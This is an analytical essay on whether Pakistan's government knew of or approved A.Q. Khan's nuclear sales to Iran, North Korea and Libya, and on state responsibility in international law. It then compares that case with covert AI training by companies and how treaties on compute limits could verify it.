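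A strategic motive explains the transfers to Iran well at the end of the 1980s, when Beg wanted an alliance of Muslim countries in "strategic defiance" of the United States. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace summary attributes to him the claim that Pakistan sought to limit American influence by empowering America's enemies, although he has denied authorising any transfer. The motive explains the larger deliveries to Iran in the mid-1990s poorly, because the two countries were then backing opposite sides in Afghanistan. It explains the Libyan case least well. Libya's biggest order was under way when Musharraf joined the American war against al-Qaeda, and he had little to gain from arming a country that Washington regarded as a sponsor of terrorism.

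Mishra, an Indian analyst, based his argument on who controlled the nuclear sites instead of on motive. The army guarded the sites, the ISI watched them, and the army most likely handled the transport of nuclear equipment, so he found it inconceivable that Khan shipped anything without approval. But KRL's guards owed their pay and prospects to Khan, which weakens the argument. Mishra also repeats a claim that about 30 Pakistani experts were working on Iran's enrichment programme by April 2000. Pakistan's government could hardly have missed their involvement, but the IAEA spent years reconstructing the programme's history and published nothing to support the claim.

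Mishra's better argument relies on the government's own defence. General Kidwai said that senior commanders had no clue about Khan's dealings with North Korea until 2000, which implies that they had some idea from then on. Mishra therefore holds Musharraf answerable for what followed, including the bomb design that reached Libya in 2001 or 2002 and a trip Khan reportedly made to North Korea in June 2002. This is a strong case for negligence or toleration, but it does not show approval.

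Simon Henderson, too, doubted that the army could have been ignorant, but his documents come mostly from Khan.

### Iran, North Korea and Libya compared

Albright took a middle position at the Carnegie discussion. He thought the transfers to North Korea had some form of higher-level support, but the transfers to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

Hassan Abbas, a scholar and former Pakistani police officer who helped investigate Khan, later divided the sales differently. His book *Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb* (2018) does not use the evidence he saw during that investigation, according to Open Magazine's *The Paradoxical State*. The table compares his conclusions with the others.

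| Sales | Feroz Hassan Khan | Albright | Corera | Abbas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, late 1980s | No sanction | Mostly no sanction | Businessmen drove the 1987 deal | Backed by Beg and like-minded officials |
| Iran, mid-1990s | No sanction | Mostly no sanction | No separate judgement | Khan's own initiative |
| North Korea | No sanction | Some higher-level support | Officials had a good idea of the barter | State approved a barter in 1994; later transfers were Khan's own |
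| Libya | No sanction | No sanction | Closer to a private business | Khan's own initiative |

All these analysts except Feroz Hassan Khan see more official involvement in the dealings with North Korea than in those with Libya. This fits Pakistan's interests, since the army wanted North Korean missiles and Pakistan had no comparable interest in Libya. Most of Libya's parts also came from workshops outside Pakistan, although some centrifuges reportedly came from Pakistan by air.

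The dates are a problem for Abbas's view of Iran, because Khan's associates made their offer in 1987 and Beg did not become army chief until August 1988. Beg had been vice chief since March 1987, so he could have known of the deal, but Zia was still in charge, and Zia's aides say he wanted to give Iran nothing substantial. Beg could more easily have encouraged later help than the first sale, but Iran told the IAEA that it had no contact with the network between 1987 and 1993. If that is true, there was little for him to encourage.

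Abbas also separates the 1994 barter with North Korea from the transfers of the late 1990s, which he attributes to Khan alone. Albright did not separate the two. The most serious allegations against the army concern the later period, when Karamat was its chief and Musharraf heard a report of North Koreans at KRL. The evidence of knowledge in the late 1990s is stronger than the evidence of approval in 1994, because Musharraf admitted hearing that report, while nobody in authority has admitted approving the barter.

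On this evidence, the sales to Libya were probably Khan's own business, and at least some senior officers probably tolerated the trade with North Korea. The second round of sales to Iran looks private, but the status of the first is unresolved. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in 2010 that neither Pakistan nor Khan had offered proof, and nobody has produced any since.

### What has come out since 2012

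Lawler also described how Musharraf reacted when Tenet showed him the CIA's proof of the sales. The title of Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025) gives the words he is supposed to have used. His anger supports the view that he had been deceived. But Lawler may have heard about it second-hand, since Tenet delivered the evidence. Musharraf would also have been furious if he had tolerated the sales and then learned that the CIA could prove them.

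In September 2005, Putin told Bush he understood that inspectors had found uranium of Pakistani origin in Iran's centrifuges, and that it made him nervous. "It makes us nervous, too," Bush replied, according to the White House memorandum. Both treated the uranium's origin as settled, but neither mentioned who in Pakistan had let the centrifuges leave the country, so the record adds little on this point.

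American records that might help are still marked as classified. They include two chronologies of the Khan network, one of them under restricted handling, that were attached to the National Security Council memo by Pan and Fly.

Pakistan's position has not changed. Its foreign ministry declared the affair closed on 2 May 2006 and said it had shared its information with the IAEA, the United States and other countries. When the IISS published its dossier a year later, Dawn reported that the ministry's spokesperson dismissed the suggestion that Pakistan might still depend on smuggling for its own programme. Khan died in 2021 and Musharraf in 2023, and the government has never published the records that Musharraf said would clear the army.

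### Whose acts the sales were

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. International courts treat many of them as a statement of the law that binds every state, although they are not a treaty. Under article 2, a state is responsible only if the conduct counts as its own, which lawyers call attribution, and breaches one of its obligations.

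Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ, whatever its rank, is the state's conduct. KRL was a government laboratory, so its director acted for Pakistan when he did his job. Article 7 extends this to an official who exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions, if he is acting in his official capacity. Musharraf's main point, that nobody had authorised Khan, therefore does not prevent attribution.

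A state is not responsible for what its officials do in a purely private capacity, so Pakistan's best argument would be that Khan was running a private business. A profit motive alone would not make his conduct private, however. In the Caire case of 1929, Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their position gave them.

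Some of Khan's sales pass that test easily. Only someone with his position could have released retired centrifuges from Kahuta or let North Korean experts visit the plant. These acts were probably legally attributable to Pakistan even if he hid them from every superior. The case for attribution is weaker for parts that workshops in Malaysia or Turkey made and sent through Dubai, because those goods did not depend on his control of KRL.

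The middlemen come under article 8, which treats a private person's conduct as the state's if that person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Khan directed some of the middlemen, but if he did so as a private trader, his directions were not Pakistan's. Sales after March 2001, when he lost the laboratory, also look more private. Any machines that left KRL's stores after that are an exception, since whoever released them still worked for the state.

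Evidence that its officials took bribes would not help Pakistan either. The Commission's commentary treats an official who takes a bribe to perform an official act as exceeding his authority under article 7, so the state may still be responsible towards other countries. If North Korea paid a general to release centrifuges, his decision would still be attributed to Pakistan.

Article 11 applies when a state acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own. The usual example is Iran, whose leaders endorsed the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and held its staff hostage. Musharraf pardoned Khan but condemned the sales, and pardoning someone for an act does not amount to adopting it.

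### The rule that was missing

Even if Khan's conduct is attributed to Pakistan, the state is legally responsible only if that conduct also broke one of its international obligations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran* reported that Shireen Mazari, who headed a government-funded institute in Islamabad, argued in 2007 that neither Khan nor Pakistan had broken any international law and that all of Pakistan's cooperation had been voluntary.

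She was right about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It binds only the states that join it, and Pakistan never did. Iran and Libya broke their safeguards agreements, but Pakistan was not legally responsible for helping them. Under article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another break a rule is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it itself. Even a signed order from Zia to sell centrifuges to Iran would not have made Pakistan responsible under that article. State approval, the most politically damaging of the three readings, would have had almost no legal consequence.

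George Perkovich (2006) argued in his review of Corera's book that writing Khan off as an evil individual lets people treat his deeds as peculiar sins and ignore the flaws in the international system. Many of the network's suppliers were in a similar position to Pakistan. Fitzpatrick told Congress that the network had broken no law in some of the countries Khan used.

Mazari's claim was too broad, however, because UN members must also obey binding decisions of the Security Council. Resolution 661 of August 1990 imposed a trade embargo on Iraq and required all states to stop their citizens from selling goods there or promoting such sales. Khan's offer to Iraq came about two months later. Resolution 748 of March 1992 required states to stop their citizens from supplying Libya with arms "and related material". Khan's network delivered assembled centrifuges to Libya in 1997, while that embargo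 was in force.

The dealings with Iraq and Libya are the most plausible breaches before 2004, though both cases have weaknesses. Iraq apparently received nothing, and a lawyer could dispute whether a centrifuge is "related material". The Security Council suspended the Libyan embargo in April 1999, more than a year before Libya ordered 10,000 machines. No comparable embargo covered Iran or North Korea during the years of Khan's known sales, so Pakistan's legal exposure is greatest over Iraq and Libya, where its officials were probably least involved.

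### What a state should know

A state can also be responsible for failing to act against what others do. The International Court of Justice established this principle in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Albania said it had not laid the mines and did not know who had.

The Court never determined who laid the mines. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines, yet Albania had warned no one. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states.

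The judges also ruled that a state's control of territory does not by itself show that it knew what happened there. But because that control keeps other states from collecting evidence there, they may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided that it leaves no reasonable doubt. Pakistan refused to hand over documents or let outsiders question Khan, so a foreign government could have used the flights, the North Korean visitors and the ISI's reports to argue that Pakistani leaders must have known.

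The comparison is limited because Albania's lookouts could see a minelayer from the shore, while Pakistani airport staff could not see into KRL's crates and had learned not to ask about them. The argument would also fail for the workshops and warehouses abroad, which Pakistan did not control.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court looked more closely at what a state should have known. It found that Bosnian Serb forces committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia had paid and armed those forces, but Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or controlled the killings, so the Court did not attribute them to Serbia. It still held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide.

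That duty, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence, begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The state must then use all means reasonably available to it. It does not have to succeed, but it cannot excuse itself by showing that those means would probably have failed.

By that standard, Pakistan's position was weak from early 1999 at the latest, when Musharraf heard about the North Koreans at KRL and left Khan in charge for two more years. The claim that Khan acted alone weakens it further, because it depends on the state having let the director of an enrichment plant supervise himself.

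But Pakistan had no treaty duty to prevent nuclear sales, and the judges in 2007 said they were interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. The general principle in *Corfu Channel* protects the rights of other states, and it is hard to say whose right a centrifuge sale to a willing buyer violates. Pakistan failed to exercise due diligence, but before 2004 other states had very little legal basis for demanding it.

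The judgment also shows that a state may lose little by withholding evidence. Bosnia had only redacted copies of the minutes of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council, and the Court declined to ask Serbia for the full text. The Court also awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian action would have stopped it.

### Resolution 1540

The Security Council passed Resolution 1540 unanimously on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for it. The resolution binds all UN members, whether or not they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against such actors. They must also account for and physically guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports.

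The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". By Pakistan's account, Khan was one. In a similar case today, a government that blamed a rogue scientist would face questions about its guards, accounts and export controls, and could be in breach even if it had not known of any sales. A government that had approved the sales could not use the same excuse, but the resolution deals less directly with deliberate transfers between states.

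None of this applied to what Khan had already done. Under article 13 of the Commission's articles, a state breaks an obligation only if the obligation bound it when the act occurred. Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, when Khan was already under house arrest and the network had collapsed.

Fitzpatrick said that the resolution had for the first time made states responsible for what leaves their borders, but that three years later follow-through was feeble "to the point of negligence". Its drafters thought agreement on common export standards was politically impossible, and they included no means of verification. He argued that the IAEA had the staff and knowledge to check nuclear export controls, but that the Council would have had to give it the job.

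## How covert AI training by a company resembles the Khan case and differs from it

Hardly any international rule forbade Khan's sales before Resolution 1540, and hardly any would forbid a company from secretly training an enormous AI model. As of December 2026, no binding agreement between states limits how much computation anyone may use for training. A comparison with Khan therefore has to assume that governments adopt one of the limits researchers have proposed.

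### Limits proposed and agreed

At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that the summit produced no binding AI agreement, though the two sides would keep discussing a way to notify each other of incidents. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety rules, but Bessent's remarks do not mention one.

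Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that America must stay ahead of China. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed it conceded that the two countries might not achieve a limit they could verify.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can understand and monitor their systems better. Fauchet (2026, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*) supports the idea but thinks it will fail unless it becomes a global agreement. A capability limit restricts what a model can do, whereas a compute limit restricts how many arithmetic operations go into training it. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but they can't tell from the tests how much computation its training took.

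The proposals for compute limits come from researchers and campaigners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for controlling AI internationally, four of which set a ceiling. One forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and the other two above 10²⁷. A company could comply with one plan and still exceed another's ceiling several hundred times over. Three of the four also set a lower level, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring.

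### What governments can already learn

The European Union comes closest to asking companies how much computation they use. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations in training. The Commission can demand technical documents that state the computation, training time and estimated energy use. Since August 2026 it can also evaluate the model and fine a developer that refuses access. But these rules cover only models that developers put on the EU market, so they probably would not apply to a company that trained a model elsewhere and kept it for its own use.

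Some leading developers also let outside evaluators test their models and occasionally examine internal data. These evaluators see only what the company shows them, so they cannot confirm that no other models exist.

The United States can learn a good deal about where the chips are, because American firms design most of the best ones. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American buyers. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions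 by renting chips in third countries. A licensing officer may now know who has the chips and in which country, but not what they are used to compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the private research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Finding where chips are is much harder than finding who owns them. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of all the chips to particular sites, although it looked only for large sites.

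### A private company in place of a state laboratory

KRL was a state laboratory, so much of what its director did probably counted as Pakistan's conduct whether or not anyone above him knew. A private company's home state would usually be responsible only for failing to prevent what it knew or should have known about. Pakistan's claim of ignorance therefore gave it little legal protection, but the same claim would be the main legal defence of an AI company's home state. That state would have more reason than Pakistan to claim ignorance and to avoid learning anything that contradicted the claim.

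The closest match in the Khan case to a company covertly training AI may be SCOPE, the private Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Libya. A government can easily be unaware of what one engineering firm is making for a customer in Dubai. Malaysia also helped its own case by publishing what its police had learned, which Pakistan never did.

An AI company might not stay so separate from its government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that future major AI projects will involve states. A company partly owned by the government, or whose main customer is the defence ministry, would look more like KRL. Officials would visit it, pay it and depend on it, so their denials would deserve about as much trust as Musharraf's.

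### Who gains from the secret

Khan's customers were abroad, and two of them, Iran and Libya, revealed much of the truth through what they showed inspectors. A company that trains a model for its own use has no foreign customers who might later confess. The witnesses are its employees, most of whom live under the laws of the state that would be denying knowledge of the training.

The host state would also have more to gain from covert training than Pakistan had from Khan's sales to Libya. Pakistan's lack of interest in a Libyan bomb suggests that Khan sold to Libya privately. Foreign governments could not infer the same about a company whose model stayed in the country, because the state might use the model for intelligence, weapons research or economic advantage. They would have good reason to be more suspicious of the state's denial from the start.

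But a state may not know about a covertly trained model, even if it would benefit from it. Officials can use the model only after somebody tells them it exists, and they should then ask how the company trained it. The company may also prefer to tell nobody, since it could use the model to speed up its research and overtake its competitors. In that case, the government would take the blame for a violation from which it had not yet benefited.

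### What each leaves behind

Training produces a computer file and leaves nothing on the equipment like the uranium particles that linked Iran's centrifuges to Pakistan. A chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterward as one used for the same months to answer customers' questions.

Investigators could trace a company's AI chips more easily than they traced Khan's equipment, which came from suppliers in 13 countries. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. With the makers' help, investigators could probably find out who bought a large number of chips, but showing what the buyer did with them would be harder.

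The IAEA had a similar problem with Pakistan because it could show where a centrifuge came from but not who had approved its transfer. The undeclared centrifuges that inspectors found in Libya were themselves a violation. In the AI case, even the violation would be uncertain, because owning the chips is legal.

The people involved are the other trace a covert project leaves. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but might miss a small one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is more pessimistic. Data centres and chips are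 the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips, so it looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes.

### Reasons not to look

Pakistani officials left Khan alone because they needed him for the bomb, and because an investigation might have exposed their own black-market purchases. A government that thinks it is in an AI race has a similar reason to leave its companies alone. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Officials in any country who believe they need such a lead would not be eager to discover that their best company had broken a limit, especially if they suspected rivals of doing the same.

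Commercial secrecy could also hide covert training, as nuclear secrecy hid Khan's activities at KRL. A company has legitimate reasons to keep officials away from its models and guard them itself. But Pakistan built KRL's purchasing network for smuggling, whereas a company's home state need not have built the company for that purpose, so the state would lack one of the excuses Musharraf used.

Chinese officials have already professed ignorance when asked about American AI chips. On 12 November 2026, a reporter asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several advanced Nvidia chips despite American export controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned," according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretning national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).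 A week later, Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reported on documentary evidence of such purchases.

In early December, US congressman Gregory Meeks said Nvidia's Jensen Huang had admitted that some of the company's chips were smuggled into China, according to Hindustan Times' *China says 'not aware of specifics'* (2026). 新浪新闻's *美议员称黄仁勋在听证会上承认，英伟达有一些芯片被转移到中国，外交部回应* (2026) reported that Mao again said she did not know the details.

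Her colleague Guo Jiakun answered differently on 9 November, when a reporter asked about 600,000 Nvidia chips reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. He told the reporter to ask the competent authorities, according to *外媒称60万块英伟达高级芯片即将被送往中国大陆，外交部回应* (孟, 2026). If the report about approval was right, some Chinese officials knew about the chips while the foreign ministry declined to discuss them. Benazir Bhutto's question about Pakistan applies here too, because "the government" may include one office that knows and another that can honestly say it doesn't.

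None of these answers is about secret training, and the export rules at issue were American, so China had not promised to enforce them. A spokesperson who says they are "not aware" also claims much less than Musharraf did when he cleared the whole army and government. But if Chinese officials tolerate the purchases, which the reports do not establish, they resemble the Pakistani officials who got used to not asking how KRL obtained its equipment.

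The one accusation in 2026 about how companies train models came in September, when American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying AI models on an industrial scale by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another. China's foreign ministry rejected this as unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Pakistan also began by denying that anything had happened, and claimed ignorance only when foreign evidence had made the sales undeniable. A government that claims ignorance may therefore have already tried denying the events themselves.

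### Twenty thousand chips for a hundred days

Suppose that a limit of 10²⁵ operations is in force and a company secretly trains a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Each chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than eight times the limit and about 86 times the strictest one that researchers have proposed. It is less than a tenth of the ceiling in the two loosest proposals, but a secret run would break their rules too, because both would require a licence above 10²⁵ operations.

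Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 such chips implies a draw of 20 megawatts for 20,000. Scher and Thiergart's 2025 edition gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000, which implies 26. Cooling may add a little more, so roughly 28 megawatts is a reasonable figure for the whole site, about what 23,000 American homes use. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the company would have spent $600 million on them before paying for a building or staff.

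| Who in the host country | What they would see | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | A customer drawing a steady 28 megawatts | What the power is for, beyond running computers |
| Planning officials | A data centre with industrial cooling | Which company will use it, if the owner rents it out |
| Customs officers and chip dealers | 20,000 chips and the name of a buyer | Whether the chips will work on one job or many |
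| Banks, auditors and tax officials | Hundreds of millions of dollars in spending | How much of it went into a single model |
| Technicians at the site | Chips busy day and night for over three months | The total number of operations, and often the purpose |
| The team training the model | Nearly everything, including the total | Whether anyone in government had agreed to it |

A government could not plausibly say that it had been unaware of the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software that searches satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They also cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Even if the number has grown a lot since, officials in most countries could keep a complete list of the ones there.

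But the government could know about the building, the chips and the electricity bill without knowing about the violation, because the company could legally have used the same chips to serve customers for those 100 days. The officials would be like the Pakistani air force crews who may have carried KRL's crates without knowing what was inside, except that the officials would have the power to ask how the chips were being used.

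Whether officials heard about the run would depend mostly on the team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of telling an official, independently of the others. If 20 people know, there is an 82 per cent chance that no official hears of it, and if 200 know, the chance falls to 13 per cent. Colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears do not decide independently, so silence among 200 people is more likely than this suggests. Even so, a government would find it harder to claim that nobody told it if the company had needed hundreds of people for the run.

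### When "we did not know" could be true

The best argument that a government really didn't know about covert training is how little time the training would take. Khan dealt with foreign customers for almost two decades, long enough for the ISI, the Americans, the IAEA and his own rivals to raise the alarm. The company in the example would need only 100 days. An official who visited the data centre once a year might see nothing unusual, and the run would be over by the next visit.

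Also, only someone keeping count would notice the violation. Pakistani officials could have counted the centrifuges in KRL's stores, but a government without reports from inside an AI company has no total to check. If it has data centre inspectors, they probably look at fire safety and energy use. If the company rented its chips abroad, the host government would see the electricity use and the home government would see the company, but perhaps neither would see enough to worry.

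Optimistic estimates of what governments could track also allow for honest mistakes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagines a deal under which the United States and China audit chip factories and trace existing chips through customer records. It estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of those chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. On Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, 15 times as many as in the example. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects. If two cooperating superpowers might lose track of 300,000 chips, an ordinary government could fail to notice how 20,000 were being used.

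These arguments work best for a single run. Ordering 20,000 chips, connecting them to the grid and hiring people to use them takes much longer than 100 days, and officials have a chance to ask questions at each stage. It would also be harder to believe that officials didn't know if the company had trained one oversized model after another, or if its rivals had been complaining about it for years.

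A government could make its denial more believable by requiring the company in advance to report its large training runs. If the company then filed false reports, they would be evidence that it had deceived the government. Pakistan had almost no such evidence. Musharraf's intercepted letter from Khan came close, but it dated from November 2003, when the network was already collapsing. For most of the relevant years, nobody had asked Khan to account for his centrifuges.

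The government's denial would also be more credible if it had not benefited from the model. Investigators could check whether the defence ministry or an intelligence service had used the model or paid for the data centre. Evidence that either had would not prove that officials knew how much computation the training used, but officials would then have to explain why they never asked.

The government's conduct after the discovery would be the best evidence of whether it was complicit, because innocent and guilty governments would behave more differently at that point than before. An innocent government could seal the company's records and let foreign investigators question staff without a minder. A guilty one would risk a great deal by doing so, since any engineer might have met a complicit official. Musharraf kept the documents and let no foreigner question Khan, though he did have a secret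 weapons programme to protect. A government that had agreed to a training limit could similarly cite trade secrets, but its excuse would be weaker, since investigators could count the computing operations used in training without learning how to build the model.

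## Rules for an AI training limit that do not depend on what a state admits knowing

If outsiders discovered covert AI training, an innocent government could choose to open its files, but nothing obliged Pakistan to open any in 2004. A treaty on training could create that obligation in advance, and could also hold a state responsible for some events regardless of what its officials knew. Researchers published several proposals with such rules in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, and the group acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

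### Responsible whether or not it knew

International law normally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only if the state failed to take reasonable steps against it. Under a strict rule, a state would break the treaty if a training run above the limit took place on its territory, regardless of what its officials knew or should have known.

Space law already has similar rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space, and a 1972 convention makes a launching state pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault.

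The draft treaty comes close to a strict rule. Each member "prohibits and prevents" dangerous AI development within its jurisdiction, and agrees not to permit any entity there to exceed the limit. But a government could argue that it can't permit something it has never heard of. The draft deals with a similar problem about motive by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. It has no such presumption about what the host government knew.

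If a strict rule, one that applied whatever a state knew, had covered centrifuges in 2004, Musharraf's account of who knew about KRL would have been no defence. He had already announced that Khan supplied three countries, so other governments could have demanded access and repairs to the system without first proving that an army chief was lying.

Under a strict rule, which holds a state responsible whatever it knew, Malaysia would also have been responsible for the parts that SCOPE made. A government that publishes its police findings would face the same penalties as one that withholds its documents, unless the penalties depend on what each did afterwards.

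Nuclear accident law has raised similar worries about fairness because it makes plant operators pay without proof of fault. Under the Paris Convention, private insurers must cover at least €700 million and governments must back another €500 million. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) asks whether such rules suit AI, where developers may be unable to foresee or prevent the harm. It also warns that they could slow a strategic industry and shut out countries with little capital.

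The point about foresight is weak for a compute limit, since a company can work out how many operations a training run will need before starting it. Capacity is a harder problem, because a small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may have nobody who can read its logs. The draft's rules on research suggest an answer. If a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, they hold all three states responsible. A compute limit could similarly bind the company's home state as well as the host.

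### Registers, licences and reports

A government can fairly be held to a strict rule only if it can find out what companies are doing. The draft would give each member 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list locations, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and governments would update it every 90 days. The 20,000-chip site in the earlier example is 1,250 times the registration threshold.

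Members would also report any training run above 10²² operations before it began, including its code, its data and the total number of operations expected. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. A government that discovered an unauthorised run would have to report and halt it.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a similar hardware inventory, which data centre operators would submit in confidence. It is modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it, but rates a public database of shipping records, company announcements and research papers as much more feasible, because independent researchers could build one without permission. Such a database might also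 undermine a later claim of ignorance, because officials would have to explain why they had missed public information.

Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as a test of complicity. A host government should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the company, suspicion falls mainly on the company, but if foreigners find the training run and the government has said nothing, suspicion falls on the government too. An incompetent government would also stay silent, so the test works best where officials had inspectors at the site and could read its logs.

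The draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it requires 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer. A similar rule for centrifuges would have mattered a good deal in Pakistan. Khan's early stock included P-1 centrifuges that KRL no longer needed, and apparently nobody outside the laboratory was counting them. Under such a rule, he would have had to leave them at Kahuta or have somebody sign a false inventory. The rule would not have caught parts that went from Malaysia to Dubai. For chips, the draft covers the equivalent route by tracking each one from the factory.

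### Papers and people

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that inspectors interview researchers and officials, and that an international judge accepted by the host country approve searches of buildings and computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

With these powers, the IAEA could have questioned Khan about the dates in his statement, which conflicted with its evidence. It could also have asked Pakistan for flight clearances and the gate passes from Kahuta. But Khan said he had advised people not to keep papers that might implicate Pakistan. A right to see records is of little use unless the treaty also prohibits destroying them.

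The rules on interviews need similar care, because both proposals would let the researcher's own government oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the inspectors. Khan could hardly have accused a general with a Pakistani official sitting beside him, and an AI engineer would be in the same position. The inspected state could instead get a recording, or a neutral lawyer could attend, but neither proposal includes these options.

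Deadlines matter too. Iran took more than four years to produce the letter showing official approval of its centrifuge purchase. Under the draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to answer it. Baker and colleagues note that if a government refuses to cooperate, the treaty could count the refusal itself as a breach or as grounds for presuming a hidden one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

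An innocent government may refuse access because it has other secrets, which was Pakistan's excuse. The same computers might train a commercial model and analyse military intelligence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how fear of spying can lead a state to restrict access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Its rivals then demand more access, which increases the fear.

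*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes a way for inspectors to check a company's private data without seeing it. Both sides inspect a program in advance, and the company runs it on the data. The inspectors see only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. But existing chips were not built to resist a determined attack by the United States or China, so Harack suggests that rival powers do the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre that both oversee.

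Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, verification could show how many operations a company had used without revealing its trade secrets, but not whether a minister had known about the training. Investigators would still need letters and witnesses for that, which governments would have reasons to withhold.

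### Inspections that no government has to request

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a powerful patron. Pakistan, which they do not discuss, fits this pattern, since the United States was best placed to press Musharraf but needed him in Afghanistan.

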